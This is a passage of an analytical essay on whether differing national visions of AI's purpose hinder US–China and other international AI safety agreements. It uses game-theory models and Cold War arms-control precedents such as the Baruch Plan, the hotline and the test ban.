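# Do different visions of what AI is for obstruct international agreements on AI safety?

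## What governments say AI is for

Through international agreements on AI safety, governments try to reduce dangers such as AI-run cyberattacks, AI that helps people build biological weapons, and systems that act against their makers' intentions. Governments have signed several of these agreements since 2023, but they describe the purpose of AI in very different ways. American companies, and lately the American president, speak of superintelligence, which usually means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The Chinese government mostly describes AI as a tool for raising productivity. India, the European Union and the Gulf states emphasize having AI under their own control. People disagree about whether such differences make a safety agreement harder to reach, or whether rivals who fear the same accident can agree to prevent it whatever each wants from AI.

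If governments' different visions of what AI is for obstruct safety agreements, negotiators have to address those differences first or lower their hopes. Otherwise, they can leave the differences alone and work on the dangers.

The US and Chinese presidents took contrasting positions on AI at a closed-door meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The meeting brought together the leaders of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific Rim economies. Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) report in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* that Donald Trump vowed there to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, which he calls "super intelligence". Xi Jinping, who chaired the session, named AI and the digital economy as engines of growth and asked members to "encourage the broad application of AI" (*Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026).

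### Terms

A vision of AI's purpose is what a government or company says AI is for and what it expects to gain from it. For example, a health ministry may buy AI to shorten waiting lists, while a company may hope to build a machine more intelligent than any person.

Two leaders with different hopes for AI can voice similar fears about it, at least in general terms. At Shenzhen, Trump also said that super intelligence has "some bad elements" that need careful management, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*. Four months earlier, at a conference in Shanghai, Xi had asked countries to ensure that AI is "always under human control", as quoted in Xiao (2026), *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

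Safety agreements differ in depth, meaning how much they make a party do that it would not have done anyway. The shallowest is a declaration, a joint text in which governments state a concern or make a promise that nobody will check. For example, *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) recounts that Xi and Joe Biden committed in late 2024 to letting only humans launch a nuclear strike. That promise does not require either military to open its command systems to the other, and outsiders cannot tell whether either had planned to do otherwise.

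An incident channel goes further. It is a standing line for one government to warn another of a serious AI accident or attack, and using it may mean admitting an embarrassing failure to a rival before knowing the cause. Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says two states that distrust each other might still want one, because in a crisis a government may have little time to tell a technical fault from a deliberate attack and so may retaliate for an accident. Xiao suggests starting small, with named emergency contact points in the relevant agencies.

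Verified limits on development are the deepest of the three. Governments would cap what a company or state may train or release, and would agree on a way to check that each party complies. By October 2026, no two governments had such an agreement for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### The route to superintelligence

This vision comes from companies more than from governments. Its supporters see the powerful system as the goal, and expect medicines and economic growth to follow from it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote in its 2018 charter that its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* sets out the usual ordering, in which AGI roughly equals human ability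 and superintelligence is the next stage. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote in a July 2026 post quoted by Xiao that the risks of approaching AGI call for "urgent action".

The White House set out the US government's aims in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), under the heading "Winning the Race". In the plan's epigraph, Trump calls it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*).

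Superintelligence plays a smaller part in the plan than all this might suggest. The innovation pillar, in AGORA's archive copy of the text, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), opens with two aims, neither of which is superintelligence: America should have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and should lead in putting them to use. The White House identifies "limited and slow adoption", particularly in large established organisations, as the bottleneck to AI's potential, more than a shortage of models. Its proposed remedies are fairly ordinary, and much of the chapter resembles Chinese industrial policy. Companies would get regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out AI tools quickly in return for sharing their results. The government's standards institute would run projects in healthcare, energy and agriculture, partly to measure how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks. Workers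 who lose their jobs would get retraining.

The White House also concedes in the plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and it proposes research on how to interpret and control them, partly because military commanders cannot rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. The pursuit of dominance has thus given the US government its own motive for some safety work.

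Trump's later language mostly renames AI without giving it a new goal. On 29 September 2026 he signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". A week earlier he had complained to the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports. The order's definition clause, which Business Today quotes, gives SI the meaning that US law already gives artificial intelligence. The statute covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set, so the new term includes programs that forecast hospital admissions.

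Public opinion seems to have contributed to the change. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* describes it as an attempt to repair AI's image at home, where 71% of respondents to a Quinnipiac University poll preferred stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. The meaning of "superintelligence" may still change, because the order gives Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to write into law. For now, Trump is praising the existing AI industry when he calls the United States the "world leader in superintelligence", as the Indian news outlet The Daily Jagran (2026) quotes him saying in Shenzhen.

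The US government says it wants primacy from AI. The White House again uses the word "dominate" in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June fact sheet that now puts cybersecurity next to innovation.

### The tool for raising productivity

China's fullest statement of what AI is for is its "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council (2025), the country's executive branch, released on 26 August 2025. The "plus" means adding AI to things that already exist. The State Council names six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation.

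By 2027 China aims to have AI broadly and deeply integrated with all six fields, and to have "new generation smart terminal devices" and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) pass 70% penetration. By 2030 it aims for their adoption rate to exceed 90% and for the "intelligent economy" to be a major source of growth. By 2035 it aims to have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society". The passage with these figures gives no denominator. Seventy per cent of households, of firms or of devices on sale would be very different achievements, so officials have considerable room to declare success.

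The State Council asks for AI in crop breeding and farm drones, in every phase of manufacturing from design to operation, and in assisted diagnosis, elder care and government paperwork. It wants AI agents in jobs where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous, and it asks officials to steer money towards uses of AI that create employment. Under a follow-up plan for factories, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre), the government is to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises.

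Under this policy, China's State Council expects AI to bring growth and modernisation, and officials would measure that gain by how widely people use AI. An American laboratory could reach its goal with a single system, but the State Council's goal requires hundreds of millions of people to change how they work.

It also calls AI "an international public good" and promises to help poorer countries build their own capacity, an offer China had made a month earlier in its Global AI Governance Action Plan.

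### The instrument of sovereignty

Sovereign AI is a state's policy of having AI, data and computing power under its own control. States that pursue it worry about dependence, because a country that rents all its AI from foreign companies can lose access when a foreign government objects. This has become easier to imagine. *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that US restrictions on foreign access to frontier models had tightened in the months before July 2026.

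India launched its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with 10,372 crore rupees, or about 104 billion. According to the Daily Jagran, the money is for computing capacity, innovation, applications, datasets and models, finance for start-ups, skills, and safe and trusted AI. India is one of the world's largest users of AI but has trouble accessing the most advanced technology and models, and the mission is meant to strengthen its own capabilities. The Indian government prefers flexible international rules that adapt to local needs over strict and uniform ones. This preference matters for safety agreements because verified limits are among the strictest and most uniform kinds of rule.

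The European Commission has had a vice-president for "tech sovereignty" since December 2024. Its AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 proposed "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI in Europe. The United Arab Emirates, in its national AI strategy, set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2031. Control over AI is partial in all these places. For example, the Emirates' largest AI campus, in Abu Dhabi, relies on American chips and partners.

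The American vision conflicts more directly with other governments' goal of running their own AI than with China's emphasis on productivity. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025) presents exports as a way to spread US standards, keep "technological dominance" and reduce the world's reliance on systems from adversarial nations. The US cannot get the whole world to run American AI if other governments run their own. According to Zhang, a researcher at the Institute for China-America Studies in Washington, most developing economies want affordable tools and infrastructure, and would rather be free to deal with both powers than choose a side.

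### How real the divide is

Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, argues in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025) that the two countries want different things from AI. He describes a few very large American companies whose leaders believe that runaway machine intelligence is close, and hundreds of small and medium-sized Chinese companies competing to sell products that are useful now, especially manufacturing robots. By his account, some people in China are interested in AGI, but that interest does not drive Communist Party policy or the investments of the entrepreneurs and local governments who build most of the country's AI. Chinese companies need revenue from customers in the ordinary economy to keep growing.

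Kulacki's evidence for this is thin. He relies on one unnamed AI expert from a Chinese university, who spoke at a dialogue in Tokyo in December 2025 that Kulacki's own organisation co-hosted. The meeting was designed to build trust, so the expert had some reason to describe China's programme as unthreatening. But others reach a similar view on other grounds. Werbach, who teaches legal studies at the Wharton School, writes that AGI is less central to the thinking of leading Chinese developers and that AI is for China "a means rather than an end". Zhang finds China's strategy "development-driven from the outset". The AI Plus text, which has pages on farms and factories, supports them.

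Kulacki concedes, however, that "the big Chinese players" are pursuing AGI as well. One of them is DeepSeek, which became famous in early 2025 for its low-cost models. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI. Xiao reports that in 2026 both Liang and Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, discussed AGI in public, emphasizing long-term development and safety evaluation. Xiao also describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models. A model that capable suggests that at least some Chinese companies care about more than applications.

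AI Plus promotes AI development as well as adoption. The State Council's supporting measures include backing for basic theoretical research, new model architectures, AI chips and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which anyone trying to build superintelligence would need. The policy also continues a 2017 national plan in which, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*, the Chinese government announced its ambition to be a global AI leader by 2030.

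Some American officials measure success much as a Chinese planner might. Werbach quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, describing the US objective as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware all over the world". A token is a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, so Krishnan is measuring use, which amounts to market share. A laboratory could build a superintelligence and still score badly on this measure if few people were allowed to run it. Kulacki describes the Action Plan as serving a "singular pursuit of AGI", which fits poorly with the plan's claim that slow adoption is holding AI back.

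The two governments differ in emphasis. Both want strong models that people use, but the Chinese government talks first about use and the US government talks first about leading. This difference may also have a cause that has little to do with visions of AI. American export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools abroad, leave Chinese companies short of computing power, and this gives the Chinese government good reason to praise cheap and practical AI. If the shortage explains much of the Chinese emphasis on use, that emphasis could fade once China has enough chips. The evidence so far doesn't settle how much the shortage explains.

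### Disagreement inside each country

In Werbach's account, the Biden administration treated AI as a race that a country could lead but might never finish. It tried to slow China's frontier development while reducing the risks that both nations face. Trump's officials treat AI as a race that a country can win, and they give less weight to anything that does not help win it. Emmie Hine, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*, sees more continuity, because competition with China underlay both policies. Her point suggests that the change in wording may overstate the change in policy.

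Trump's officials also differ on what AI is for. Krishnan counts tokens, while Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, has said that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us", which Zhang takes as a sign that policy has moved from promoting innovation towards guarding an advantage. The Department of Energy treats AI as a laboratory instrument. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes a programme that joins national laboratories, supercomputers and scientific data to speed up discovery.

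All three visions also exist inside China. Large companies pursue AGI, and the State Council pursues adoption. Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that the Chinese government has also taken up DeepSeek's models in a push for what it calls "algorithmic sovereignty". The Party also wants to use AI to govern. Kulacki writes that its leaders see AI as one tool among many for managing the lives of 1.4 billion people, and the State Council does call for AI in public security management and in "maintaining and shaping national security".

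Spending and conduct do not always match official statements. The White House called adoption the bottleneck, while American companies, according to The Daily Jagran, have been investing heavily in computing infrastructure and frontier models. Trump promises prosperity for everyone, but Zhang argues that demand from the wider US economy has been hard to generate, and that government procurement, defence and national security have become more important in sustaining AI development.

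Shortly before the Action Plan came out, the US government again allowed Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, to export its H20 chip to China. According to Hine, this was part of a trade deal in which China eased its restrictions on rare earth exports. The decision fits Werbach's reading of dominance, in which the Trump administration wants American technology to spread, even to Chinese users, because it expects to gain innovation and leverage from other people's dependence. It would make no sense if dominance meant keeping China weak. A Chinese negotiator who took Trump's epigraph literally would therefore have wrongly assumed that the US would never agree to the deal.

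## How a difference of purpose could block an agreement

Different visions of what AI is for could block a safety agreement by lowering trust. A negotiator who misreads what the other side wants from AI may turn down a deal that both governments would have accepted. A government's vision can also change how much danger it sees, how much it expects to gain from winning the AI race, and how much it thinks it would lose by holding back.

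Political scientists have long studied how such judgements make agreements fail. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, starts from the fact that no higher authority can make states keep their promises. The security dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. He argues that two states are more likely to cooperate when both gain a lot from cooperating, both would be hurt by a breakdown, neither would gain much by cheating or lose much by being cheated, and each expects the other to cooperate.

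Jervis uses two games to show the difference these conditions make. In the stag hunt, hunters eat well if they all stay at their posts, but one who runs after a rabbit leaves the others with nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, so the hunters need only be confident that the others will stay. In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence isn't enough, because a player who is sure the other will cooperate does best by cheating. If they play only once, both cheat, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

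### The danger a government sees

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts the public statements of AI experts into three groups. Under the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence will be able to neutralize everyone else's defences with little effort. Under the extinction doctrine, people will lose control of superintelligence and probably die out. Under the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work but will neither overturn the balance of power nor end civilization.

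A government that holds the replacement view has little reason to sign a treaty against superintelligence, since it would be accepting limits to prevent something it does not expect to happen. It might still compete hard in AI for commercial reasons. Amadori and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who asks whether nuclear deterrence would have worked if leaders had held vastly different ideas of how destructive the weapons were.

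However, these doctrines are forecasts of what AI will do, while a vision is a statement of what somebody wants from it, and people who share one may not share the other. Supporters of the dominance and extinction doctrines largely agree about how powerful AI will become but disagree about whether its makers can control it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants democracies to lead in AI and has also put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" at between 10% and 25%. Amadori and colleagues concede that many experts hedge across the doctrines in this way. Their taxonomy also draws mostly on individual experts and company leaders, so it is weak evidence of what governments believe.

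### The prize for winning

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing before they attack it. It rests on four assumptions:

- AGI is feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some rival is already racing, or is likely to.

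A vision of AI matters most for what it assumes about whether the winner will gain a decisive advantage. A government that wants AI for factories and clinics can come second and still get most of what it wants, but for one that expects the winner to dominate everyone else, coming second could mean losing its independence. This affects cooperation because, as Jervis explains, a state can wait to see what the other side does only if it could survive being cheated. Otherwise it has to act first. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union take a lead, and supporters thought a Soviet lead would bring catastrophe.

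Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma to show how the size of the prize changes the problem. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because a race brings several catastrophic risks at once, including nuclear instability. They cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 3, because a small lead may not be decisive and rivals can steal models or sabotage data centres. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation and perhaps deterrence would lower the risks. This makes the game a stag hunt, in which neither side wants to race if it trusts the other not to.

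The numbers illustrate Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's judgements but cannot prove them, and the two ask readers to look only at the order of the payoffs. They take no position on whether a state should race against a rival that is certain to race. They consider such certainty unrealistic, partly because a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race.

### The cost of restraint

Supporters of racing expect well-controlled AGI to cure diseases and speed up growth, so they see every year of delay as a loss. A government with more modest hopes for AI would see delay as a smaller loss, but it might object to other kinds of restraint.

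A cap on the largest training runs would have little effect on the farm drones and assisted diagnosis promoted by China's AI Plus policy, but a rule requiring long safety tests before anyone deploys an AI agent would put the policy's adoption targets at risk. An American laboratory aiming at superintelligence might instead accept slower deployment in order to keep training. Two governments could therefore fear the same accident and still each propose a rule that mainly restricts the other. A government that wants sovereign AI might accept a cap it has no prospect of reaching, yet refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

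Differences of purpose can also help negotiators. If each side cares most about a different thing, each can give up something the other values more. Two governments that both want to be first to superintelligence cannot make such a trade, at least within AI policy.

### Trust in the other side's motives

The American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has written that China has "a vastly different vision for AI than we do", namely authoritarian population control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the passage as an example of the fears behind an AI race. An official who shares Andreessen's view will think a Chinese lead threatens American freedom, and will doubt any Chinese promise of restraint. Jervis argues more generally that states are less afraid of being exploited when their ideologies are compatible, because losing would harm them less.

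Governments also misjudge how they look to others. Jervis quotes Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty that any nation claiming the treaty was directed against it should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Acheson knew that the alliance was defensive, so he took Soviet objections as a sign of guilt. An American official who regards talk of AI "dominance" as a slogan could misread Chinese alarm in the same way. But suspicion is sometimes justified, and Jervis also describes how British leaders before the Second World War contributed to the destruction of Europe by treating Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

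In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) apply this reasoning to the United States and China. The three risks are being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war, and losing control of AI. They think that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence but may feel compelled to if Americans keep saying that a race is under way. Their evidence is China's public statements and behaviour, and the absence of the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. This evidence might not reveal a hidden programme. Rendall and colleagues also quote a warning that officials in a race might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative were falling behind.

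### Other explanations for failure

When two governments with different visions of AI fail to agree, the reason may be rivalry rather than the visions. Military or economic rivals often worry about relative gains, meaning whether a deal helps the other side more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how strong the rivalry is. Under this formula, which doesn't include what either side wants AI for, a state that pauses alone becomes less secure as its rival advances, even if its own AI is as good as before.

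Agreements may also be blocked because compliance is hard to verify. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and they doubt that states would accept the monitoring needed to enforce limits on development. Better algorithms may eventually allow people to build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are somewhat more hopeful, because frontier AI may still need very large computing clusters, which are fairly easy to see. However, inspectors could learn commercial or military secrets while checking the clusters.

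Domestic politics is another explanation. According to Rendall and colleagues, the tech industry does much of the lobbying behind the race narrative. They compare this lobbying to past cases in which groups with inside information and a stake in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. This explanation is hard to separate from the visions, because a company that wants lighter regulation has a motive to promote the vision that justifies it.

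The explanations lead to different expectations. If weak verification is the obstacle, better inspection should bring agreement even if the visions don't change. If relative gains are the obstacle, rivals should fail to agree even when they want the same thing from AI. If domestic politics is the obstacle, a government's position should shift when a lobby gains or loses influence, even if the government's stated purpose stays the same.

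### A worked game

It helps to write out every outcome, including those that officials tend to overlook. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memo favoured building after comparing what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, but it left out the possibility that neither would build.

The following game and its round numbers are invented for illustration and don't come from any of the papers. Two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or to race. A state that races alone wins a prize worth W, and the other state gets 0. If both make the same choice, each gets half of W. A catastrophe would reduce each state's payoff by 1,000. Its probability is zero if both restrain development, 6% if one races and 10% if both race.

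Multiplying the loss by its probability gives each state an expected loss of 60 if one races and 100 if both do. A state that races alone therefore expects W − 60, and the other state expects −60. If both race, each expects W/2 − 100.

A government's vision of what AI is for affects the game by changing the size of W. Suppose a government that expects superintelligence to bring dominance puts W at 200, and one that wants AI mainly for productivity puts it at 60. The table gives a state's expected payoff in each situation.

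| Value of the prize | Both restrain | It races alone | Only the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W = 200 | 100 | 140 | −60 | 0 |
| W = 60 | 30 | 0 | −60 | −70 |

A state with W = 200 does better by racing, whatever the other state does. If the other holds back, racing brings 140 instead of 100. If the other races, it brings 0 instead of −60. Two such states will both race and get 0, although mutual restraint would have given them 100 each. They are in a prisoner's dilemma even though they have the same vision.

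A state with W = 60 does better by restraining, whatever the other state does. It gets 30 rather than 0 if the other restrains, and −60 rather than −70 if the other races. Two such states both restrain, because neither expects a large prize, and get 30 each. A shared vision alone does not prevent a race, as the pair with W = 200 shows.

In a mixed pair, the state with W = 200 races and the state with W = 60 restrains itself, giving them payoffs of 140 and −60. Here the difference in vision blocks a treaty. Mutual restraint would cut the racer's payoff from 140 to 100, so it would refuse a limit even if inspectors could check it perfectly. Two states with W = 200 would both welcome an enforceable limit, since it would raise each state's payoff from 0 to 100. The restraining state in the mixed pair could offer the racer something in return for its agreement, perhaps trade concessions, because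 a limit would raise the restraining state's payoff by 90 and lower the racer's by 40. That works only if the two can trade something they value on a common scale.

### When the danger grows

If the probability of catastrophe rises to 12% when one state races and 20% when both do, a state with W = 200 expects only 80 from racing alone. It therefore prefers to restrain if the other restrains, which gives it 100. If it expects the other to race, it still races, because −100 is better than −120. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, and two such states can agree if each trusts the other. A state with W = 200 does not need that trust when its rival has W = 60, because the rival restrains in any case. Both can then restrain, for payoffs of 100 and 30, without either government changing its mind about what AI is for.

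*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result with a fuller model. It assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and varies the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, the gap between the leader and the laggard, and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. When states think losing control would be bad enough, pausing serves their own interests. When they are nearly level, fear of the rival's first-mover advantage can produce a race. Under other conditions in the model, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

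Roussel and colleagues also argue that people increasingly see the danger, which would make a pause more likely. They cite polling in which 64% of Americans opposed building superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But a poll of the public does not show what cabinets think, and two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a call to prohibit superintelligence.

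*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, whoever causes it, so the harm doesn't affect a player's decision whether to race. Greater danger therefore doesn't stop states from racing, and they race in more situations where they expect to end up worse off.

The disagreement depends on whether a state lowers the risk by holding back. In the worked game, a second racer raises the probability of catastrophe from 6% to 10%, so a state facing a racer lowers the risk by four percentage points if it holds back. If holding back made no difference to the risk, that state would always do better by racing too, however small the prize. Officials who believe the danger is the same whatever they do therefore have little reason to hold back, even if they are frightened.

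### Why a channel might be easier than a limit

An incident channel leaves both states free to pursue their own aims. Suppose the channel helps governments contain accidents and so cuts the original risks by a quarter, to 4.5% if one state races and 7.5% if both do. The mixed pair's payoffs rise from 140 and −60 to 155 and −45. Each state gains 15 and so has reason to accept the channel, although one still races and the other still holds back. Two states with W = 200 would still race, but each would get 25 instead of 0.

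The benefit has limits, because a safety measure can encourage racing by making it less dangerous. With the risks cut by a quarter, the state with W = 60 gets −45 against a racer whether it races or restrains. If the channel cut the risks any further, that state would start to race as well. The effect is worse where fear is holding two ambitious states back. If both states have W = 200 and the risks start at 12% and 20%, cutting the risks by a quarter raises a lone racer's payoff from 80 to 110, which is more than the 100 it gets from mutual restraint. Both states could then end up racing, with a payoff of −50 each.

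The benchmark *GT-HarmBench* (2026) also matches different kinds of AI cooperation to different games: capability races to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and standard-setting to games in which the players mainly need to make compatible choices. This is the benchmark's own classification, so it shows that the distinction is reasonable but not how governments behave.

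Rendall and colleagues give a practical reason to expect the same pattern. No state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, so each has a motive to share solutions. They think joint safety research might succeed even where attempts to restrict AI fail.

### What the game leaves out

The game treats each state as a single decision-maker with one vision, although the American and Chinese governments each contain several. It leaves out companies and voters. It also assumes that the two states are equally capable, agree on how likely a catastrophe is, lose nothing by restraint except the chance of winning alone, and play only once. Jervis notes that repeated play makes cooperation possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side can respond to the other's earlier moves. Breaking a large deal into small steps helps for a similar reason, since a state cheated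 at one step loses little.

The model also omits relative gains, and including them changes the results considerably. If two states with W = 60 each subtract half of the other's payoff from their own, racing alone is worth 30 to a state and mutual restraint is worth 15. A state whose rival races gets −35 by racing and −60 by restraining. Both therefore race, and in the original units each ends up with −70 instead of the 30 it would get from mutual restraint. So two governments that agree AI is a tool for productivity could still fail to reach an agreement, purely because they are rivals.

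### What to look for in the cases

Governments with very different visions of what AI is for should still be able to agree on incident channels and shared safety research, provided that both fear an accident and the channel does not expose much that they want to hide. If governments refuse even a channel that is easy to set up and run, and cite the other side's aims as the reason, then visions obstruct agreement more than we would expect from the game. Visions are probably not to blame if governments refuse because the channel would reveal military secrets.

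Visions of what AI is for are likely to matter much more for limits on development, such as proposals for a worldwide moratorium. The clearest sign would be a government rejecting a limit it knows inspectors could check, because it would have to give up what it wants from AI. Limits are also likely to fail between governments that both hope to win a large prize from AI, until they can verify each other's compliance. An agreement on deep limits between governments with sharply different visions would be evidence against the claim, unless one of them received something valuable in exchange or both had come to see AI as much more dangerous.

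A government's signature on a declaration reveals little about whether different visions of AI obstruct agreement, because nobody will check whether the government keeps its promise. A refusal to sign is more informative, because a government that rejects such a promise is objecting to something in the text or to the other signatories.

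## Cold War rivals and shared dangers

The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about property, elections and religion, and each expected its own system to outlast the other's. They still made agreements about nuclear testing, collisions at sea, biological weapons and smallpox. Most of these agreements would have been impossible if rivals had to share aims before they could reduce a shared danger. They also failed badly in a case where both governments wanted much the same thing from a new technology.

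### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* traces the plan to a board of consultants who followed the lead of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the facilities and materials for making a bomb, which would reduce the need for inspectors to catch violators. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the United Nations, added "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto.

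Both governments would have given up a great deal. The United States would have surrendered the world's only atomic weapons in stages, as controls came into force. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its bomb project before it had a bomb, accept foreign control of sites on its territory, and do without its veto in an organization where most members sided with Washington.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Governments would first ban atomic weapons and destroy "existing stores" of them, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946). All of those stores were American, and governments would discuss how to enforce the ban only after destroying them.

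In public, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned Baruch's plan as a way to keep the American monopoly. Stalin's papers, which the historian David Holloway describes in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show some worry about how this opposition looked. A Soviet scientific adviser complained in October 1946 that his delegation seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November Stalin approved an offer of permanent inspection bodies, but placed them within the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. At the end of the year, ten of the twelve members of the UN commission voted for Baruch's proposals and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the plan went no further.

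Franklin Lindsay, an American official and aide to Baruch, blamed the wide differences between the two societies. After speaking privately with a Soviet diplomat who wanted his country to pursue its policies without outside interference, Lindsay concluded that no understanding based on trust was possible "between the two systems of government".

The Soviet evidence supports a simpler explanation. Stalin launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. Both leaders thought the prize was large and neither trusted the other to forgo it, as with the two ambitious states in the worked game. Baruch's penalties were meant to solve that problem, but Moscow had no reason to see the UN majority as a neutral judge.

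The Soviet Union made a new proposal in 1947, which negotiators rejected. A former adviser to the French delegation, writing in the IAEA Bulletin (1986), thought it closely resembled the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which governments signed two decades later.

### The hotline

In 1962 both superpowers included better communication between leaders in their draft disarmament treaties. But the Soviet Union would not separate it from the rest of its disarmament programme, according to the historical introduction to the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) that set up the hotline. The Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 made this urgent. That December the United States suggested that governments could adopt measures against accidental war one at a time, and the two countries signed the memorandum on 20 June 1963.

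The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to very little when they set up the hotline. Each government would maintain the link on its own territory and deliver messages promptly to its leader. The line was a telegraph cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The two sides exchanged teleprinters free of charge and shared the cost of renting the cable. Each supplied the coding tapes for its own messages, so neither had to reveal the codes it used for other communications.

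The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow carried text, and there was never a red telephone. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* explains that the two governments chose text because leaders talking by telephone would have depended on hurried translation. The hotline cut the time for a message from hours to minutes. Operators tested it every day, so each side would soon notice if the other let it lapse.

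Washington and Moscow used the hotline almost two dozen times during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. The United States used it to explain the movements of its Mediterranean fleet, which Moscow could have taken for preparations to intervene. Richard Nixon used the hotline in 1971 and 1973, and later agreements added satellite circuits and fax. Nobody can say how those crises would have gone without it, but the two governments probably would not have kept paying to improve it if they had doubted its value.

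A hotline can still fail if one side stops answering. In February 2016, Seoul closed a joint industrial park in response to missile tests, and North Korea then ignored calls from the South for almost two years.

### The test ban

Open-air nuclear tests harmed people who had no part in the Cold War. In 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific reached the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat. *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* reports that people blamed the fallout for one fisherman's death and the illness of several others, and that India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for an end to testing.

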